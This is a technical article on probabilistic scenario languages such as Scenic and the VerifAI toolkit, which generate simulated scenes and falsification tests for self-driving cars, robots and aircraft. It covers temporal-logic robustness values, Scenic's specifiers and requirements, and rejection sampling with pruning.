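# Probabilistic scenario languages for testing learned perception and control

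## How learned perception and control are tested in simulation

A probabilistic scenario language is a programming language for describing the surroundings in which a machine must work. One short program describes a family of situations, such as the ways a car can be badly parked at the side of a road, and a computer can sample as many specific situations from it as an engineer wants to test. Engineers use these languages to test machines that depend on neural networks, such as self-driving cars, robots and aircraft that taxi themselves. The main one is Scenic. Its companion toolkit, VerifAI, runs the situations in a simulator and looks for those in which the machine fails. Both come from the University of California, Berkeley.

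A neural network in such a machine handles perception, control, or both. Perception turns raw sensor data, such as a camera image, into information about the world, such as the presence of a car 14 meters ahead. Control turns that information into steering, throttle and braking. Either job is "learned" when a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of a person writing the rules by hand.

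Driving around and waiting for mistakes is a poor way to test a learned perception network. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim et al., 2020) points out that collecting and labeling real data is slow and expensive, and that some of the cases a system most needs to handle, such as car accidents, are too rare or dangerous to collect. A simulator can produce a thousand near-collisions overnight and label each image correctly and automatically, because it records the position of every car. Testers must still define what counts as a failure and decide where to look for one among an enormous number of possible situations.

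### Why nobody can specify "recognize a car"

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. For a sorting program, it fits in one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. Given that specification and a model of the program and its surroundings, a verification tool can either prove that the program meets the specification or return a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) concluded that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to write such a specification for the part of a car that tells humans from other objects.

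A specification for a car detector would have to define, for every image a camera could produce, whether it shows a car. Those images include cars half hidden by a truck, cars in fog, and photographs of cars on the side of a bus. A specification that complete could more or less serve as the detector itself, without a neural network. *CAMUS*, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, traces the same obstacle to the inputs, whose distribution nobody can formally specify. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, reports it for networks that feed camera-based estimates to a driving controller.

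Seshia, Desai and colleagues collect many partial requirements in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. For example, shifting or enlarging a car within an image should not change the answer to "is there a car?", and a network that approves loans should not reject the richer of two otherwise identical applicants while approving the other. Such requirements catch some errors, but no set of them defines what a car is.

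In 2016, Seshia and colleagues proposed writing specifications for the whole system instead of the network. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera delivers images, a network detects obstacles in them, and a controller applies the brakes. The system as a whole must keep its distance to every obstacle above a safe minimum whenever the vehicle is moving. A computer can check this requirement from positions and speeds alone, without reference to pixels, cars, or learning.

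Testing learned perception and control together requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. If the network misses an obstacle in one image, the car brakes later than it should, the next image shows the obstacle closer, and the error is either corrected or grows. Scoring a detector on a fixed set of photographs does not measure this feedback. A detector that misses one frame in fifty may be safe if the misses are scattered, but may cause a fatal crash if they occur consecutively just before an intersection.

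Moving the specification up to the level of the vehicle makes it possible to write, but not easy, because someone still has to decide which exceptions to allow. Workshop slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America give an example in which "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car because it needs an "unless". If another driver rams a car waiting at a red light, the car has crashed but done nothing wrong.

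Engineers also test detectors outside the control loop. The simulator's records serve as the specification that a detector otherwise lacks. If the simulator placed two cars in an image and the network detects only one, the output is wrong, and the image also counts as a counterexample. This method works only for images that the simulator generated.

### Searching over meanings instead of pixels

Long before these tools existed, researchers knew how to make image classifiers fail. They took an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would flip the label. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, survey the methods. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, computes for every pixel value the direction in which a change would increase the network's error, and then moves all of them by the same small amount ε in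 their respective directions:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the network's error on the image, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to each pixel value, and δ is the change added to the image. When ε is small, the altered stop sign looks the same as the original to a person, but the network may label it a yield sign. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example.

Dreossi and his co-authors considered this work important but insufficient. A pattern of tiny pixel changes may not correspond to anything that happens on a road, and a wrong label may not matter, depending on what the car then does. The number of possible images is also enormous. A 1000 by 600 pixel color image consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, which gives 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images, almost all of them noise.

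Their alternative was to search over a semantic feature space. A semantic feature is a quantity with a meaning in the world, such as a car's color or the hour of the day, and the semantic feature space is the set of all combinations of the features an engineer has chosen. A renderer connects this space to the pixels. In the notation of Seshia, Desai and colleagues, it is a function R that maps a short vector s of meaningful values to an image x:

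R(s) = x

The search picks a vector s, and the renderer turns it into the input x. The network under test receives only x. In a closed-loop test, the simulator takes the renderer's place and turns s into an entire run.

Dreossi and colleagues studied an emergency braking system that uses Inception-v3, an image classifier. They generated road images that varied only in another car's distance ahead, its sideways position, and the brightness of the picture. The network misclassified images in several parts of this three-dimensional space. One misclassified image showed a car too far away to be a hazard, while another showed a car slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that missing it could break the safe-distance rule. A count of wrong labels would treat the two errors alike. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes them by defining an input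 as adversarial if it leads the whole system to violate its specification.

In a later journal version of the 2018 paper, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi argue that robustness to pixel changes is unnecessary when those changes don't make the system fail, and that engineers of small devices can save effort by not pursuing it. This seems right for chance changes in weather and traffic, but less convincing when someone may deliberately tamper with the camera feed. The 2018 paper acknowledges that arbitrary pixel changes deserve study for security reasons.

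The semantic search can also miss failures, because it only finds those that show up along the chosen features. If the feature vector has no entry for low sun on wet asphalt, no test will include it. But the search describes each failure by a distance, a sideways offset and a brightness, which an engineer can read and act on.

### Temporal logic and the robustness value

A rule such as "keep your distance" applies over a stretch of time, so a computer needs a notation for time to check it, which temporal logics provide. The variants that matter for vehicles are signal temporal logic and the closely related metric temporal logic. Their formulas compare measured quantities with thresholds, join these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, while "eventually" requires it to hold at one moment at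 least. These operators can be nested. For example, "always, eventually within 30 seconds, the gap is at least 15 meters" allows the gap to fall below 15 meters as long as it recovers within 30 seconds each time.

A plain verdict of true or false would be enough to judge a finished run. For a search it is a poor guide, because a thousand passes in a row give no hint where a failure might lie. Most tools therefore compute a robustness value, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and whose size measures by how much. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive and describes the version that uses minimum and maximum as the most common one in testing. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give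 its rules, which amount to the following:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| quantity ≥ threshold | quantity minus threshold |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the minimum of A's values over the interval |
| eventually A | the maximum of A's values over the interval |

Suppose a simulator records the distance between the ego (the vehicle under test) and the car in front at four moments: 9, 7, 4.5 and 6 meters. The rule is "always at least 5 meters". Subtracting 5 from each distance gives 4, 2, −0.5 and 1. "Always" takes the minimum, so the run's robustness value is −0.5, which means the ego broke the rule by half a meter at the worst moment. Under "eventually at least 5 meters", the same run would score the maximum, 4.

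The rule can be weakened to "always, if the ego is moving, at least 5 meters", where "moving" means a speed of at least 0.1 meters per second. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the value at each moment is the larger of the values for "not moving" and "at least 5 meters". If the ego drives at an ordinary speed for the first two moments and is stopped for the last two, "not moving" has the value 0.1 at the third moment, which is larger than the distance value of −0.5. The four values become 4, 2, 0.1 and 1, and the run passes with 0.1. This calculation compares meters with meters per second, so the robustness value depends on how the engineer happened to scale them. The minimum also ignores everything except the worst moment, so a car that dips to 4.5 meters once scores the same as one that tailgates at 4.5 meters throughout.

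Even so, a search can try to minimize the number. Searching for a test in which a system violates its specification is called falsification, and it has a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. One task uses a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The formula is "always, for 15 seconds, altitude above zero", and the tools look for a starting roll, pitch and yaw from which the aircraft still crashes. Another task requires a car with an automatic gearbox to stay below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds. If one pattern of throttle and brake yields a top speed of 80 and another yields 118, both runs pass, with values of 40 and 2, and the second is the better place to continue the search.

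A counterexample found by falsification is easy to confirm, and the competition's organizers do so by analyzing the inputs that each team submits. But a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed a failing input.

### Programs that stand for distributions

The search also needs a description of the situations worth trying, because drawing them blindly does not work. Fremont and colleagues give the example of placing 12 cars uniformly at random, which leaves some facing sideways or backward and some occupying the same space. A test set full of such images is of little use for testing a driving system.

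Probabilistic scenario languages describe scenarios with probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so the same input can produce different results on each run, and the program defines a probability distribution over those results. Programmers can also add conditions, which remove any results that violate them from the distribution. In Scenic, for example, a few lines that read rather like English can specify a car at a random point on a road, facing within 5 degrees of the direction of traffic and visible from the ego vehicle.

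A scene is one configuration of objects and conditions at one moment, including positions, headings, car models, weather, and time of day. A scenario is a starting scene together with how its agents act over time. A scenario program is code that defines a probability distribution over scenarios. It can be as general as "a car on the road" or so specific that it fixes one car at one position, but useful programs mostly fall in between. Programs in that middle range can describe accidents and near-accidents as readily as quiet traffic, so rare events are no harder to generate than common ones.

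The program also records the engineer's assumptions about the environments in which the system will work. A good test result applies only to those environments.

### One turn of the test loop

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a collection of driving tests, includes a typical scenario program. The ego car drives straight across a four-way intersection and brakes when anything comes within a safety distance, while a second car follows its own lane. The program specifies ranges for several values: the safety distance can be 10 to 20 meters, the second car's target speed 7 to 10 meters per second, and the ego car's braking force half to full.

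A test begins when a sampler picks one value for each open quantity, say 12 meters, 9 meters per second and 80 percent. The simulator sets up the resulting scene and computes the motion step by step, sending inputs to the ego's software and applying the steering and braking that come back. It then returns a trajectory, a record of where everything was at each moment. A monitor evaluates the specification on that trajectory and produces a score. The sampler then picks the next values, and an active sampler, unlike a passive one, uses the earlier scores to pick them.

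*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit built around this loop. VerifAI stores each counterexample as a row in an error table, whose columns are the semantic features, so that an engineer can look for what the failures have in common. The toolkit and the simulator run as separate programs that exchange messages, and VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box. Because VerifAI needs no equations for the tires or the camera, it works with the simulators that industry already uses, but for the same reason it usually produces counterexamples rather than proofs.

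Chang and colleagues ran 30 tests for each of 227 scenario programs, and each test took about 20 seconds. Run one after another, the tests would take roughly 38 hours for each driving system. Because testing takes this long, the choice of the next test matters a good deal.

A handful of simulators recur in this work. CARLA and MetaDrive simulate road traffic, Webots is a general robotics simulator that also handles cars, and X-Plane is a flight simulator. Researchers also use images from Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial video game, because earlier work had shown that networks trained only on such images can perform well on real photographs. To connect Scenic to a new simulator, an engineer writes an interface and a world model. The interface translates scenes into the simulator's format. The world model is a Scenic library that defines the object types, such as cars, and the map, including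 the roads, since Scenic itself contains only general geometry.

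## The Scenic language: describing a badly parked car

Scenic began in Sanjit Seshia's research group at Berkeley, and its designers first described it in a technical report in April 2018. One of them, Daniel Fremont, is still its main maintainer, according to Scenic's *Credits*. The language extends Python with words for geometry and chance. Fremont and colleagues created a new language rather than a library for an existing probabilistic one because a library could not easily offer the phrases they wanted for placing objects, and because their own language could rule out constructions that slow sampling down.

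One of their examples is a car badly parked at the curb, seen from another car. In the syntax of Scenic 3, with Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator, the program takes five lines:

```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

### The five lines

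Line 1 loads the game's world model, which defines `Car`, `curb` and `roadDirection`. `curb` is a region, meaning a set of points in space. `roadDirection` is a vector field, which assigns a direction to every point, here the direction of traffic.

Line 2 creates a car and makes it the ego, whose camera takes the picture. The line can omit the position because `Car` is a class, a template with a default value for every property. A tutorial from the Scenic project gives the main defaults: the position is a random point on the road, the heading is the traffic direction at that point, and the width and length are those of the car's model. Fremont and colleagues chose the model from 13 vehicles in the game with equal probability and based the color on statistics about real cars. Scenic evaluates the defaults separately for each object, so a second `new Car` gets its own position, model and color.

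Line 3 picks a random point on the part of the curb visible from the ego. An `OrientedPoint` has a position and a heading but no body, so it never appears in the image. Because the curb region has a preferred direction, the point faces along the road, so it defines a local coordinate system in which "left" means away from the curb, whichever way the street runs.

Line 4 sets how badly the car is parked. `Range(10, 20)` draws an angle and `Uniform(1, -1)` draws its sign. The simpler `Range(-20, 20)` would put the car within 10 degrees of straight half the time. `tilt` stands for one drawn value, so two cars that used it would be turned by the same angle.

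Line 5 creates the parked car. Scenic measures headings anticlockwise from north, so without `relative to roadDirection` the car would point 10 to 20 degrees away from north. On an east-west street, it would be almost perpendicular to the road.

A `param` statement can add a time of day and one of the game's 14 kinds of weather. Scenic passes these values to the simulator without interpreting them.

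This program works with only one game. For road traffic, Scenic also has an abstract world model that defines lanes, cars and pedestrians without reference to any simulator. Fremont and colleagues ran one program written for this model, unchanged, in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. World models can also describe settings without roads. Another of their examples places a Mars rover in a field of rocks, with a bottleneck that forces the planning software to evaluate routes that climb over a rock.

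### Specifiers

`left of spot by 0.5` and `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` are specifiers. A specifier sets one or more properties of an object and may depend on other properties that must be set first.

Fremont and colleagues designed Scenic's position specifiers around the many ways people describe a place. "Three meters west of the taxi", "three meters left of the taxi" and "one lane left of the taxi" can be three different spots, and Scenic has a specifier for most such descriptions. For example, `beyond taxi by (0, 3)` means 3 meters behind the taxi along the camera's line of sight, a quick way to hide one car behind another.

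Scenic has to select the parked car's model before it can place the car, because the car's position depends on the model's width. "Half a meter from the curb" describes the gap between the curb and the car's side, but Scenic stores a car's position as its center. The center is therefore 0.5 meters plus half the car's width from the curb, which is 1.4 meters for a car 1.8 meters wide and 1.75 meters for a bus 2.5 meters wide.

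In an ordinary language, the programmer would pick a random model, calculate the position from its width, and pass both to the function that creates the car. The model then appears in two places, and anyone who wants a bus has to change both to match. A special function for cars near curbs would hide this duplication, but the next programmer would need another for cars near curbs with a fixed model, and so on. In Scenic, the programmer adds a `with model` specifier to line 5, and Scenic adjusts the position to match.

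For the parked car, in two dimensions, the dependencies are these:

| Property | Supplied by | Needs first |
|---|---|---|
| model | class default | nothing |
| width and length | class default | model |
| position | `left of spot by 0.5` | width |
| heading | `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` | position |

The heading depends on the position because traffic flows in different directions at different points. `left of spot` also supplies the spot's heading, but only optionally, so `facing` overrides it.

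Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* sets out the procedure that produces this order:

1. If two specifiers supply the same property with the same priority, Scenic reports an ambiguity error. `new Car at (1, 2), left of spot` fails for this reason.
2. Scenic lists every property the object must have, including those its class defines.
3. It pairs each property with the specifier of highest priority, or with the class default if no specifier supplies it.
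4. It draws a graph of which specifiers need which others, and reports an error if the graph contains a cycle.
5. It sorts the graph so that everything a specifier needs comes before it, and evaluates the specifiers in that order.

The order in which the programmer wrote them makes no difference.

An object's properties can depend on each other in a cycle, as in `new Car left of (10, 20) by 1, facing toward ego`. The point (10, 20) has no direction, so "left" has to mean the car's own left, and Scenic needs the car's orientation to compute its position. But `facing toward ego` requires the position to compute the orientation. It is possible to solve the two conditions together, but Scenic only evaluates properties one at a time, so it rejects the line. Replacing (10, 20) with an oriented point removes the cycle, because "left" then depends on that point's orientation instead of the car's.

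### Which scenes survive

*Scenic: A Language for Scenario Specification and Scene Generation* defines the distribution over scenes in two stages. It first ignores the program's requirements and gives each scene the probability that the program's random choices produce it. It then excludes runs that violate a requirement and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If `x` comes from `Range(0, 1)` and the program contains `require x > 0.5`, then `x` is uniform between 0.5 and 1. In practice, the tool draws scenes until one meets every requirement.

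A `require` statement sets a hard requirement, a condition that every generated scene must satisfy. It can express conditions that are awkward to construct directly, such as "the second car has the ego in its 30-degree field of view". An engineer can also narrow an existing scenario without changing its code by importing it into a new program and adding requirements there.

Scenic imposes some requirements automatically. Objects must not overlap, and they must lie inside the workspace, the area the world model allows. Until version 3, they also had to be visible from the ego. The programmer can switch off the overlap and visibility checks for individual objects.

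These defaults can reshape a distribution that looks fixed. Suppose the parked car is 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide, on a straight street whose edge is the curb. Line 5 puts the car's center 1.4 meters from the curb and turns the car around that center. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the nearest corner is 12 centimeters short of the curb. It touches the curb at about 13.5 degrees, and at 20 degrees it extends more than 20 centimeters past it. Fremont and colleagues required cars in the game to stay on the road, so under that rule Scenic would reject every steeper tilt than 13.5 degrees, roughly two thirds of the draws. Longer cars would fail more often, so the accepted scenes would also contain fewer of them than the even choice of models suggests. Widening the gap between the untilted car and the curb from 0.5 to about 0.72 meters would restore the full range of tilts for this car. The program's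 text doesn't show this effect, so an engineer who cares about the distribution should plot the accepted scenes.

### Requirements enforced some of the time

A soft requirement, written `require[p]`, takes a fixed number p between 0 and 1. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, Scenic enforces the requirement only with probability p, so the condition holds with probability at least p. Whether that lower bound follows depends on when Scenic randomly decides if it will enforce the requirement.

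Suppose a condition holds in 10% of raw scenes and p is 0.5. If Scenic tosses a coin once per scene and keeps the result until it finds an acceptable scene, then it enforces the condition in half of the final scenes, and the condition holds in all of those. In the other half, the condition holds in the usual 10%. The overall share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%.

Now suppose Scenic tosses the coin again at every attempt. Out of 100 attempts, 10 meet the condition and pass whatever the result of the toss. Of the other 90, 45 pass on the coin toss. Only 10 of the 55 accepted scenes, or 18%, therefore meet the condition.

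For a condition that holds in a fraction q of raw scenes, the two shares are:

- one toss per scene: p + (1 − p)q
- a new toss at each attempt: q / (1 − p(1 − q))

With one toss, the share is always at least p, but with repeated tosses it reaches p only if q is at least p / (1 + p), or a third of all raw scenes when p = 0.5. Repeated tossing would therefore break the guarantee for rare conditions, where an engineer is most likely to want it.

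The formal definition by Fremont and colleagues makes the toss part of the program's run and discards runs that violate a requirement. Read literally, this gives 18%, although the guarantee in the same passage is "at least p". But in the procedure described in *Scene Generation*, Scenic first decides which requirements to enforce for the sample, then draws the random values and checks them. After a rejection, it redraws the values but enforces the same requirements. This procedure yields 55% and keeps the guarantee, so the paper's definition needs to be corrected.

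There are exceptions. By default, Scenic gives up on a scene after 2000 attempts, so if a condition holds in one raw scene out of 5000, Scenic finds an example only about a third of the time. If the script responds to a failure by requesting another scene, Scenic makes a new toss, and with p = 0.5 the condition then appears in about 25% of the finished scenes. Rejected simulations can have a similar effect, because version 3 by default tries to simulate each scene only once, and Scenic makes a new toss for each new scene.

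Fremont and colleagues suggest using soft requirements when generating training sets, for example to make sure that at least 90% of the images show a car driving on the right side of the road. But the probability p in a soft requirement applies to each scene separately, so it does not guarantee that share of a finite set. If the condition almost never holds by chance, a set of 100 images made with p = 0.9 will contain fewer than 90 such images about 42% of the time, so an engineer who needs a fixed number has to count them.

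### Mutation and the ban on random branching

Engineers often start from a single known scene, such as a recorded near-miss, and want variations on it. They can write the scene with exact coordinates and add `mutate taxi`. Scenic then adds normally distributed noise to the taxi's position and heading, with standard deviations of 1 meter and 5 degrees unless the class sets others. `mutate taxi by 2` doubles both standard deviations, and `mutate` alone applies to every object created so far. Scenic adds the noise after evaluating the program, so a car placed "left of the taxi" does not move with it. Scenic then checks the requirements, so a mutated taxi still cannot end up inside another car.

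Scenic's one major restriction is that an `if` statement or a loop may not depend on a random value, except inside behaviors, the code that steers agents during a simulation. `if tilt > 0` is therefore illegal, and so is a loop that creates a random number of cars. Fremont and colleagues accepted this limit because a program without random branches has a fixed structure, which Scenic can analyze before sampling to rule out scenes that can't meet the program's requirements.

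Programs can do much of what people use branches for in other ways. A program can pick a random element from a list, or filter the list first, for example to choose among the roads with exactly two lanes. The restriction on branching matters most when the set of objects itself should vary, as in "if it rains, add a broken-down truck". For a still scene, the simplest solution is usually to write two programs.

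### Scenic 3.0 and later

Early versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a rectangle. This suits cars seen from above, but it ruled out some ordinary scenes. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner under a table. The two rectangles overlap, so Scenic 2 treated the scene as a collision and rejected it. Scenic 2 also ignored occlusion, so it could label a car as visible when it was hidden behind a building. A perception network trained on such labels would learn to report cars that don't appear in the camera image.

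In Scenic 3, an object can have any shape that a mesh (a surface made of small triangles) can describe. To check visibility, Scenic traces straight lines from the viewer and tests whether they reach the object before hitting anything else. These calculations are slow, so Scenic uses faster tests for easy cases. Vin and colleagues credit these tests with speeding up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1000.

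An orientation in three dimensions needs three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tipping sideways). The extra angles made some of the old phrases ambiguous. An aircraft "facing toward" a runway might only be turned toward it, or might also have its nose pointed down at it. Scenic 3 keeps `facing toward` for yaw alone and adds `facing directly toward` for yaw and pitch together.

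Scenic 3 makes an exception to the rule against double definitions in order to handle hills. A car 10 meters ahead of another on a slope would be partly underground if Scenic measured the distance in a straight line along the first car's heading. The programmer can therefore write `ahead of` and `on road` together, although both supply a position. Scenic uses `ahead of` to set the position, then uses `on` to project it onto the road surface. For orientation, `on` has the higher priority, so the new car lines up with the road rather than with the car behind it.

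Vin and colleagues tested a vacuum cleaner, the iRobot Create, in simulated rooms with chairs tucked under a table and toys on the floor. The specification required it to clean more than a third of the room within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations each with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys, and the average robustness value fell as the number of toys increased. With 16 toys, 44% of the runs violated the specification. This result is unsurprising, and 25 runs per setting is a small sample, but Scenic 2 could not have generated these rooms.

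In a Scenic 3 driving example, a car approaches an intersection behind a row of buildings, and the ego car must yield to it. Scenic 3 accepts requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, so one line can specify that the crossing car stays hidden until it is within 75 meters. For earlier data sets, researchers had to remove wrongly labeled images by hand.

The new version also changed what existing programs mean. Objects no longer have to be visible from the ego unless their class requires it, as the game's `Car` class does. The Scenic project's change list also records a fix to `left of` another object, which had ignored that object's size. Older programs therefore placed cars closer together than specified. As a result of these changes, a Scenic 2 program can run without errors in the new version but define a different distribution.

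The language remains in active use. ScenicRules (2026) is written in it, and CARLA's manual includes a guide to Scenic in version 3 syntax. The release notes for Scenic 3.1.0 list an interface to MetaDrive, experimental support for simulated sensors, and a way to save measurements from a run directly to files. They also list a fix to `roadDirection` in the general driving library, which had sometimes returned a heading of zero (north) on road shoulders and inside intersections. Because of this bug, a car parked "10 to 20 degrees off the traffic direction" on a shoulder could have pointed roughly north whichever way the road ran.

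## Sampling scenes from a program: bumper-to-bumper traffic

Before a simulator can load a scene, Scenic has to draw one that meets every requirement, and crowded scenes make this hard. Fremont and colleagues wrote a program of about 20 lines for bumper-to-bumper traffic, in which the ego faces three lanes of four cars each. In Scenic 3 syntax, with the constants filled in, the ego and the middle lane look like this:

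```
ego = new Car with visibleDistance 60
midCar = carAheadOfCar(ego, Range(1, 3), wiggle=Range(-5, 5) deg)
createPlatoonAt(midCar, 4, dist=Range(1, 3),
    wiggle=Range(-5, 5) deg, model=CarModel.defaultModel())
```

Both helper functions are a few lines long. `carAheadOfCar` puts a car 1 to 3 meters in front of the ego, angled at most 5 degrees from the direction of traffic. `createPlatoonAt` adds three more cars ahead of that one in the same way. Similar code creates the outer lanes, 3.5 meters to the left and right, each starting up to 2 meters further forward or back.

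One scene takes about 40 random values, not counting colors. They include the ego's position, which can be anywhere on the map's roads, and the model of each of the 13 cars. Scenic then checks that every car is on the road, that no two overlap, and that all are visible from the ego.

The program's gaps prevent most overlaps, but it has no rule that places the ego on a wide road. If the cars are 1.8 meters wide, the three lanes need at least 8.8 meters, so they can't fit on an 8-meter road. On a straight one-way road 10 meters wide, they fit only if the ego's center is within 0.6 meters of the middle, and a uniformly random position is that close 12% of the time.

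### Guess, check, start again

Scenic draws all the values, checks the requirements and, if any of them fails, discards the whole scene and starts again. This method is called rejection sampling. Its cost depends on the share *a* of draws that are valid. Every scene takes at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − a the sampler is back where it started, so the average number of attempts N satisfies

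N = 1 + (1 − a)N, which gives N = 1/a

Scenic needs about 8 attempts per scene on average if 12% of draws are valid, and 200 if 0.5% are. The number varies considerably between scenes, and at 0.5%, about one scene in 20 takes more than 600 attempts. If no draw is valid, the sampler runs forever unless it has a limit. An engineer who sees a long run of failures cannot tell from it whether the requirements contradict each other or are just hard to meet.

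In return, the accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines. Suppose the program draws scene x with probability f(x). The probability that x is the first valid scene is then

f(x) + (1 − a)f(x) + (1 − a)²f(x) + … = f(x)/a

Dividing by a is the rescaling step in the definition of a Scenic program's distribution. If one valid scene was twice as likely as another before the check, it still is afterward.

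The share of valid scenes can shrink quickly as objects are added. If each of 12 cars independently had a 70% chance of an acceptable position, 1.4% of scenes would pass, and at 50% each, one in 4096 would. Programmers can counter this by placing objects where they are likely to be valid. In a simpler program with one car besides the ego, Fremont and colleagues wrote `Car visible`. Scenic at that time already required the car to be visible, but adding `visible` makes Scenic draw the car's position from the ego's field of view, a sector of about 630 square meters, instead of from every road on the map.

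### Four ways to prune

Before sampling, Scenic can also rule out positions that cannot occur in any valid scene, which Fremont and colleagues call pruning. According to Scenic's documentation, pruning is the last step in compiling a program, so it runs once per program rather than once per scene. It removes only positions from which every draw would fail, so it raises the share of draws that are valid without changing the distribution of accepted scenes.

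The rules use two geometric operations. Eroding a region by a distance r removes every point closer than r to its edge. Dilating a region by r adds every point within r of it.

Containment pruning applies when an object must lie entirely inside a region, such as a car on a road. Scenic erodes the region by the shortest distance from the object's center to the object's edge. For a car 2 meters wide, that distance is 1 meter, so on a road 10 meters wide the center must be in the middle 8 meters. Without pruning, a fifth of all draws would land outside that strip, where part of the car would be off the road whichever way it faced. Scenic still has to check each scene, because some positions inside the strip also fail. For example, a car 5 meters long that stands across the road needs 2.5 meters on each side of its center.

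Orientation pruning uses requirements on the angle between two objects. Suppose two cars must face in opposite directions and be at most 40 meters apart. The map divides the roads into polygons, each with a single traffic direction. For each polygon P, Scenic finds the polygons Q₁, Q₂ and so on whose direction is compatible with the requirement, and keeps only

P ∩ dilate(Q₁ ∪ Q₂ ∪ …, M)

where M is the maximum distance, here 40 meters. On a long one-way street that meets opposing traffic only at its far end, Scenic keeps the last 40 meters. A car anywhere else on the street would have no permitted partner within range. If each car may deviate from the traffic direction by up to δ, Scenic allows an extra 2δ when it compares polygons, so that it does not discard a pair that only just qualifies.

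Size pruning works well for the traffic jam. The program's offsets put the centers of the outer lanes 7 meters apart, so a polygon narrower than that cannot hold all three lanes. At least one car must be in another polygon, so Scenic can discard every part of the narrow polygon that is more than M from every other polygon. M is a little over 60 meters, because the ego must see every car and its viewing distance is 60 meters. Scenic therefore keeps only the stretches of a long, narrow road that are near other roads.

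Fremont and colleagues added reachability pruning when they extended Scenic to moving agents. It applies when an object must reach a region within a time T. If the object's speed cannot exceed S, it must start within S × T of that region. For example, a car that must enter an intersection within 10 seconds and never exceeds 15 meters per second must start no more than 150 meters away. If the car must also stay on the road, Scenic can measure the distance along the road, which excludes a parallel street that is nearby but a long drive away.

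Scenic currently applies only the containment and orientation rules, according to its documentation. If so, the traffic program no longer benefits from the size rule, which was designed for programs like it.

### What guessing costs

Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable program they tried needed several hundred attempts at most and produced a scene within a few seconds. Pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more. They refer to an appendix for details, but its experiments concern the accuracy of a car detector, so readers cannot tell which programs or pruning rules account for the saving.

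A few seconds per scene is acceptable when the simulation that follows takes about 20 seconds, as in ScenicRules. But it is easy to write programs for which guessing fails. Fremont's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Improvisation* (2019), gives a two-line example that places 30 cars in a large, congested intersection. If the intersection is 30 meters square and the cars all face the same way, the chance that no two overlap is below one in a million, according to a rough calculation that treats each pair of cars as independent.

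A better sampler cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Fremont notes that the example amounts to a packing problem, and that even very simple geometric packing problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all of them efficiently.

*ProbRobScene* (2020), which presents a scenario language for robots that handle objects, reports that rejection sampling often works in two dimensions but needs far too many attempts in three once a program has more than a few geometric constraints. If a constraint allows a fifth of the range along each axis, it keeps 4% of a square but only 0.8% of a cube. *ProbRobScene* instead computes the region that satisfies all the constraints on an object and samples from it directly. This requires regions with simple shapes, in this case convex polyhedra (solids with flat faces and no dents), whereas roads with bends and junctions are not convex.

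### Moving from one valid scene to the next

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods don't start from nothing each time. They take a valid scene and propose a small random change, such as moving one car by half a meter. In the common case where a change and its reversal are equally likely proposals, the method accepts the change with probability

min(1, f(new) / f(old))

where f is zero for any scene that violates a requirement. If the method refuses the change, it counts the old scene again. Over a long run, each scene then appears as often as the program's distribution requires.

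The long run is a weakness for test generation because neighboring scenes in the chain are nearly identical. The chain can also get stuck. Small moves cannot shift a traffic jam from one wide road to another through a narrow street, since every scene on the way would be invalid, so the chain would produce jams on only one road. The method also needs a valid scene to start from, and Fremont points out that finding one can be the hard part. Fremont and colleagues left these methods to future work in 2019, and Scenic's documentation still describes rejection sampling.

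### Solving for a scene

A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy a set of requirements. Babikian, Semeráth and Varró (2023), in *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search*, translate abstract constraints on vehicles into numeric ones and search for positions on a real road map that satisfy them. Constraints in their language can also be checked for contradictions before the search begins, so the engineer doesn't wait for a search that cannot succeed.

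In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve for the starting scene and the motion together. They fix each car's path along the center of its lanes, so they only need to determine how far along the path the car is at each moment. They split this motion into a few periods of constant acceleration and treat the starting position, speeds, accelerations and durations as unknowns. They can then express a test as a set of equations and inequalities, such as one in which another car starts to brake when the ego is 30 meters from the point where their paths cross.

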